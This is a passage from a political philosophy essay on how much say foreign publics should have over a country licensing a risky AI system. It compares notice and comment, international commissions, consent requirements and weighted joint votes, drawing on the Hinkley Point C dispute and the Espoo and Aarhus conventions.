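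### What happened at Hinkley Point

Hinkley Point C, a pair of nuclear reactors on the coast of south-west England, tested both conventions. In 2009 the British government concluded that its new nuclear plants were not likely to have significant effects abroad. It accepted that a major accident could spread radioactivity to other countries but considered such an accident extremely unlikely. In March 2013 it approved the plant without the formal cross-border consultation set out in the Espoo Convention.

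Austria thought that Britain was relying too heavily on its estimates of accident risk at the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant. Umweltbundesamt's *Hinkley Point C* (2013), an expert statement from Austria's environment agency, warns that calculated probabilities of rare accidents are only rough indicators. The British authorities considered Austrian expert advice. The Court of Appeal's *An Taisce v SSECC* (2014) quotes their reply, which called the advice broadly sound on technical matters but objected to its implication that decision-makers would have to consider the consequences of a severe accident, however unlikely, unless someone could prove it impossible. An Taisce, an Irish conservation charity, challenged the plant's approval in the English courts and lost.

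By contrast, an Irish minister had written to Britain in January 2011 that Ireland would rather use existing contacts between officials than seek a formal consultation, according to the Oireachtas' *Developments at Hinkley Point C Power Plant* (2018), the record of a hearing in the Irish parliament. Those contacts were useful. Officials from the two countries met twice a year, Irish experts visited nuclear sites, and the governments set up an early-warning system. Irish scientists also modelled five possible accidents at the new plants, with yearly chances ranging from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 33 million. The most likely would require controls on Irish food or farming for days or weeks, and the worst for many years.

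But the minister's letter also meant that nobody formally asked the Irish public. At the hearing, the acting chair, who had been in the cabinet in January 2011, remembered little about the day it considered the matter except that the government was in crisis.

Complaints under both conventions eventually succeeded, at least formally. The Aarhus committee adopted its findings on 19 June 2017, according to a statement in the Oireachtas (2017). The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention* reports that Britain had failed to give the German public a reasonable chance to take part. According to The Energy Mix, a UN committee also found that Britain should have discussed a possible accident with its neighbours, and asked Britain to suspend work on the site.

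In a letter to the German environment ministry, *Espoo Implementation Committee Recommendations* (2017), the British energy department (BEIS) denied that Britain had broken the Espoo Convention but offered Germany twelve weeks to comment. It promised to publish a response, and to consider what its regulators could do if scientific evidence showed that significant effects abroad were likely. The offer came four years after the approval, and construction continued.

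Britain notified Ireland about the next plant, Sizewell C, in July 2020, while the application was still open, and Ireland consulted people nationwide. Britain approved the plant two years later and told the Irish government, as Wicklow County Council's *Decision on the Development Consent Application for the Sizewell C* records. The dispute over Hinkley may therefore have improved the procedure, but no foreign objection stopped either plant.

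Norland's licence would raise the same argument about what counts as "likely". Its one in a thousand chance of catastrophe is fifty times the chance of the most likely accident the Irish scientists modelled, but few people would call it likely in the ordinary sense. Under the Espoo Convention, two governments that disagree about whether significant harm is likely can ask an inquiry commission for advice. That would help Merrow only if the commission considered how bad the harm would be as well as how probable.

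As written, the convention would probably not cover the licence. Its automatic duties apply to a list of activities that includes refineries and large power stations but not AI. Norland might therefore have to warn its neighbours about smoke from a gas plant that supplies a data centre, but not about the AI system running in the data centre. The convention also excludes impacts "exclusively of a global nature", so it might not cover a system that endangered every country. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and China is not a party.

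A new treaty could extend the same procedure to AI. To be useful, it would have to require notice before a company trained or tested a dangerous model, since several of the 2026 incidents happened during tests. It would also have to limit secrecy, because the Espoo Convention lets states protect commercial and security information, which in an AI case could include most of the evidence.

### A commission that can overrule the host

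Consultation leaves the final decision to Norland. An international commission of the kind Stilz suggests for Peru and Bolivia would make that decision instead of Norland or either public.

Stilz prefers this to a joint vote when voters know little about the people across the border or don't care enough about them. Fellow citizens learn something about one another's lives through schools, newspapers and friends. She doubts that ordinary people in the Netherlands and the Central African Republic know much about each other's interests. A commission can hire people to find out. If the nurse's hospital would lose power in a cyberattack, her evidence could change the licence conditions even if hardly anyone in Norland had heard of the hospital.

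How much the commission could help her would depend on its powers. If it only published opinions, Norland would be in much the same position as Britain after the findings about Hinkley Point. The commission would need the power to see the company's test results, including secret ones, and to order changes or cancel the licence. It would also need the power to suspend work while it considered a case. The Aarhus committee reached its findings more than four years after Britain approved Hinkley Point C. A ruling that late might still matter for a reactor, which takes years to build, but AI companies replace their models within months. By then, Norland's company might have released several newer and more capable systems.

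An Taisce's lawsuit was also a form of contestation, and it shows a limit of using the host country's courts. The Irish charity could challenge a British decision before British judges, which many foreigners cannot do. But the judges had to decide whether ministers had applied the law properly, not whether Irish people should accept the danger. A commission could have a wider task, though its members would still be applying somebody's standard of acceptable risk, so it matters who writes that standard.

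### Representation by governments

Merrow's government could speak for the nurse when states write that standard. But the international bodies that now discuss AI have much less power than Stilz's commission would have, so this may not give the nurse more influence than a hearing would.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report each year on what research shows about AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and others. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first meetings for Geneva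 in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both the panel and the dialogue cover only non-military AI.

Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect a company, refuse a licence or order a state to compensate anyone. The panel could still give Merrow an account of the danger that did not come from Norland or its company. The dialogue lets a small country ask questions in public, but Norland does not have to change anything in response.

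The United States and China could do far more because they host most of the leading developers. They have been holding separate talks with each other. Earlier talks had one notable result, a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. These announcements set no limit on what either country's companies may build.

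An agreement between the two governments could make people in Merrow much safer, as the promise about nuclear weapons may already have done. It would give them protection but no say, since Merrow isn't part of the negotiations. The two governments could also agree on a level of danger that suits them both but is too high for everyone else.

Representation has another weakness, which Ireland's letter illustrates. A government that can speak for its people can also decline to, perhaps because it has other priorities. Merrow's ministers might keep quiet about the licence in return for a trade deal. The nurse would therefore be better off if she could bring complaints herself, whatever her government preferred, as people can under the Aarhus Convention.

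### Requiring consent

If Merrow had a veto, Norland would have to offer terms that Merrow accepted, which might include better safeguards or medicines supplied at cost. This would help with a problem Nozick saw in paying people afterwards, where the party imposing the danger keeps all the gain from the exchange.

States already require consent for some hazards. Under the Basel Convention of 1989, an exporter may not ship hazardous waste to another country until that country's government agrees in writing. This works fairly well because each shipment has a destination, so only a few governments have to agree, and if one refuses, the exporter can send the waste elsewhere or keep it in the country it came from.

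The danger from Norland's system could reach any country. If it threatens every country and each one holds a veto, 192 other governments must agree. Even if each were 99 per cent likely to agree, independently of the rest, the chance that all would agree is about one in seven. A government might refuse because it honestly fears the system, wants a larger payment than the others got, or wants to protect a rival company of its own.

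The parties to the Espoo Convention have deadlocked over a much smaller matter. They usually adopt decisions by consensus. They were supposed to rule on whether several countries had complied when they met in Minsk in June 2017, and Bankwatch's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017) criticizes them for not endorsing any decision. The Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019) reports that when they met again in February 2019, they adopted most decisions by consensus but put the one on Hinkley Point C to a vote. It passed with the support of three quarters of the parties voting. The deadlock had delayed the ruling on the plant, which Britain was already building, by twenty months.

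If the parties can't agree, the default stands. If Norland needs consent before it starts, deadlock keeps the system switched off, which may satisfy people who fear it. But delay can also cause deaths. The version of the licence that comes with new medicines lowers each person's overall risk of death in Merrow by two in ten thousand a year. If another country's veto delayed that licence by a year, about 2,000 more people in Merrow would be expected to die. And if the rule required consent to restrict a system that was already running, deadlock would leave it running.

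The UN Security Council, the one international body that can bind nearly every state, could in principle order a country to shut down a dangerous AI system. But the United States and China, the countries most responsible for the risk, are both permanent members, and either could veto the order.

A more workable rule might require consent from a large share of the exposed countries instead of all, or let a single country delay a licence until a commission had answered its objection. Merrow would lose its veto but could still force Norland to explain itself before the danger began.

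### Thirty million against ten million

In Stilz's pollution case, some defenders of the all-affected principle would let Peruvians and Bolivians vote together on a common environmental policy. If the 30 million Peruvians knew how the smoke affected their 10 million neighbours and cared about it, they might vote for limits even if this made them somewhat worse off. But if the factories were a national champion that many jobs depended on, and nearly all Peruvians wanted them to keep running, the Peruvians would easily outvote the Bolivians, whose air would stay just as dirty despite their vote.

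The Bolivians might be worse off than before, because Peru could now say that Bolivia had taken part in the decision and lost fairly. Miller adds that letting outsiders in can backfire, because a majority that faces new critics may harden its position. He complains that people who want to enlarge an electorate tend to assume the newcomers will change the result in their own favour. In his view, we first need a theory of how the voters will behave once they are together.

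Norland and Merrow have the same populations as Stilz's Peru and Bolivia, so her objection applies directly to a joint vote between them. It does not apply to the countries that actually host frontier AI. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so in a world vote on an American licence, Americans would be the small minority, as Bolivians are in Stilz's example. Even if every American supported the licence, it would need the votes of nearly 48 per cent of everyone else.

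This removes one reason for preferring a commission, but it could harm Americans, because people elsewhere might vote to close an American company when their own country had a competing one. That would be a very large-scale example of what Miller calls "sinister interests", meaning interests opposed to those of most people in the group that someone wants to join. Stilz's concern about ignorance also applies, since most of the world's voters know little about the jobs and towns that depend on the company.

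The other 96 per cent don't form a single group either. Merrow would have about one vote in 800, and the nurse could be outvoted by Indians, Nigerians and Brazilians as easily as by Norlanders. Whether a world vote would protect her depends on what all these people want.

### What people outside the United States might choose

Two large surveys from 2025 give little reason to assume that the rest of the world would stop an AI system with a stated chance of catastrophe. Both covered AI more generally, and no worldwide survey has covered whether to license such a system.

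For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across these countries, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 42 per cent felt both equally, and 16 per cent were more excited. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, where about half of adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea.

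*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with two in five in advanced economies. People in emerging economies would dominate a world vote because they make up most of the world's population.

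If these attitudes carried over to catastrophic risk, a world electorate might be less cautious than an American one. A nurse in Merrow who feared the system could then be safer if only Americans voted. But that is a big assumption, because someone can welcome a chatbot that helps her children with their homework and still oppose a one in ten thousand chance that they die. Many of those surveyed had also probably never considered the question, and people may answer differently after they hear the arguments.

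In the Melbourne study, 70 per cent of people thought that AI needed regulation, and about three quarters wanted international laws. Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. So people seem fairly open to AI but much less willing to let the two main host states decide about it alone. An international regulator would fit these views at least as well as a world vote.

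### Giving more votes to people with more at stake

Bolivians would do better in a joint vote if their votes counted for more. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that a person's vote should be weighted in proportion to how much the decision affects her relative to others.

Angell and Huseby imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and each person loses on the issue she cares about most. If the person most affected by each proposal has more than half the voting weight on it, all three pass. Angell and Huseby think this weighting gives people more control over their own lives, and they take such control to be the main reason for letting affected people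 vote at all. Equal votes seem fair to them only when people have roughly equal stakes.

There are three Peruvians for every Bolivian, so Bolivians voting together would win if each of their votes counted more than three times as much as a Peruvian's. That weighting seems reasonable if the Bolivian is losing her lungs and the Peruvian might have to change jobs.

The licence is different because the catastrophe would kill Norlanders too. If everyone in both countries faces the same chance of death, their largest stakes are equal. Norlanders also have jobs and tax revenue at stake, so weighting votes strictly by stakes would give each of them slightly more weight than a person in Merrow. Weighting would help Merrow only if its people faced a greater danger. If Norland had better hospitals, for example, the catastrophe might kill one person in fifty there and one in ten in Merrow. Weighting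 votes by the chance of death would then make each vote in Merrow count five times as much as one in Norland, and Merrow would hold 62.5 per cent of the weighted vote.

Angell and Huseby argue that the money involved doesn't determine how strong an interest is, in reply to the possible objection that rich people would get more votes because they own more things that decisions can affect. A few poor people who might lose a place essential to their way of life can have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment. Angell and Huseby also think autonomy matters more to people who have little of it.

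Angell and Huseby reject two other schemes. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power, to divide as they liked among the decisions that affected them. The nurse could use most of hers on the licence, but she would have less for decisions about her own town's hospital. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would give extra weight to people whom society has treated unjustly, which would help Merrow if it is poor. Angell and Huseby think votes should reflect what is at stake in the decision itself, and that other policies should deal with injustice.

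All such schemes require someone to measure the stakes before the vote. Doctors could do this for pollution by counting cases of lung disease, but the stakes of the licence depend on how likely the catastrophe is and whom it would kill. Much of the disagreement between Norland and Merrow is about those two questions. A government that wanted to win could argue for the forecast that gave its own people more weight, and the officials who chose the forecast would have more power over the result than most voters.

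### Could anyone organise the vote?

*Who Should Decide?* explains why a world vote may be too much to demand. Valentini minded her exclusion from the 2016 British referendum more than her exclusion from that year's American presidential election, partly because only Britain could easily have included her. An American presidential election open to everyone affected would be impossible in a world of separate states, and attempting one would be disastrous. Since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, she concludes that the United States did not wrong her by excluding her.

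A world vote on each AI licence would meet similar obstacles. Billions of people, many in countries without free elections, would have to vote again whenever a company built a more capable model. Norland could not cite these obstacles to refuse a vote with Merrow alone. Governments could also choose a small group by lottery to represent everyone. In 2021 a Global Assembly of about 100 people, drawn by lottery from around the world, discussed climate change before the UN summit in Glasgow. It had no power over the summit, but it showed that such a body can meet.

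Valentini's other reason for minding about the referendum was that it could change the terms on which she had moved to Britain. She compares this to changing a contract, where either everyone who signed should take part in the change or the change should leave the rights of those excluded as they were. She admits the comparison is open to challenge, since every member state had always been free to leave the Union.

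People in Merrow have no such understanding with Norland today, but they would if Norland signed a treaty promising inspections and a power to suspend dangerous systems, and Merrow relied on it in deciding not to build its own defences. If Norland's parliament later repealed those promises by a simple majority, Merrow's people could complain as Valentini did, whatever they thought about voting on licences. A treaty could prevent this by requiring Merrow's agreement to any change that weakened its people's protection.

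### What the protection view can accept

Supporters of the protection view deny that being exposed to a danger entitles a person to join the electorate that creates it. They can accept a form of say, however powerful, because it protects people or gives them the justification they are owed. They would contradict themselves only if they held that exposed people must have it whether or not it served those purposes.

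On this test, even supporters who have doubted whether Norland owes Merrow a hearing can easily accept notice and comment, because Norland can't weigh Merrow's interests properly without finding out what they are. A commission that can overrule Norland is harder to accept, because Norland's parliament loses the final decision. But Stilz already holds that a people's right to govern itself does not include endangering others, and without such a body Norland would judge its own case. Supporters should therefore want the commission, and want Merrow's government to help write the rules it applies.

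They can accept a limited veto, because a person with a right can often waive it. If a licence exposed Merrow to more danger than the agreed rules allowed, Norland would have to refuse it unless Merrow accepted the danger, perhaps in return for medicines. Below that limit, Merrow would have no veto, just as pedestrians cannot forbid careful driving. A national government would be waiving the rights of people who disagreed with it, so the power to waive should be narrow and should never cover a danger that could destroy the country.

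A joint vote is the form of say that supporters of this view would find hardest to accept. A supporter could recommend one where it would protect people better than a commission, for instance if both publics were well informed and the commissioners were corrupt. But she could not say that Merrow's people were owed a vote simply because the licence might kill them. She would be giving up the view if she thought they were owed one out of respect for their judgement, no matter how safe they were.

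| Form of say | Who can use it | What the host must do | Can it stop the activity? | Can the protection view accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment | Exposed people and their government | Assess the danger, consider objections, give reasons | No | Yes |
| Contestation before a commission | Exposed people, their advocates and their government | Show its evidence, defend the licence, obey the ruling | Yes, if the commission can suspend or cancel licences | Yes |
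| Representation by states | Governments with a seat | In today's UN and US–China talks, very little | Not at present | Yes, especially for writing the rules |
| Required consent | Each government that holds a veto | Offer terms that the other side accepts | Yes | Only for dangers above an agreed limit |
| Joint vote, equal or weighted | Voters in both countries | Accept the result | Yes, if opponents have enough votes | As a means of protection, but not as a right that comes with exposure |
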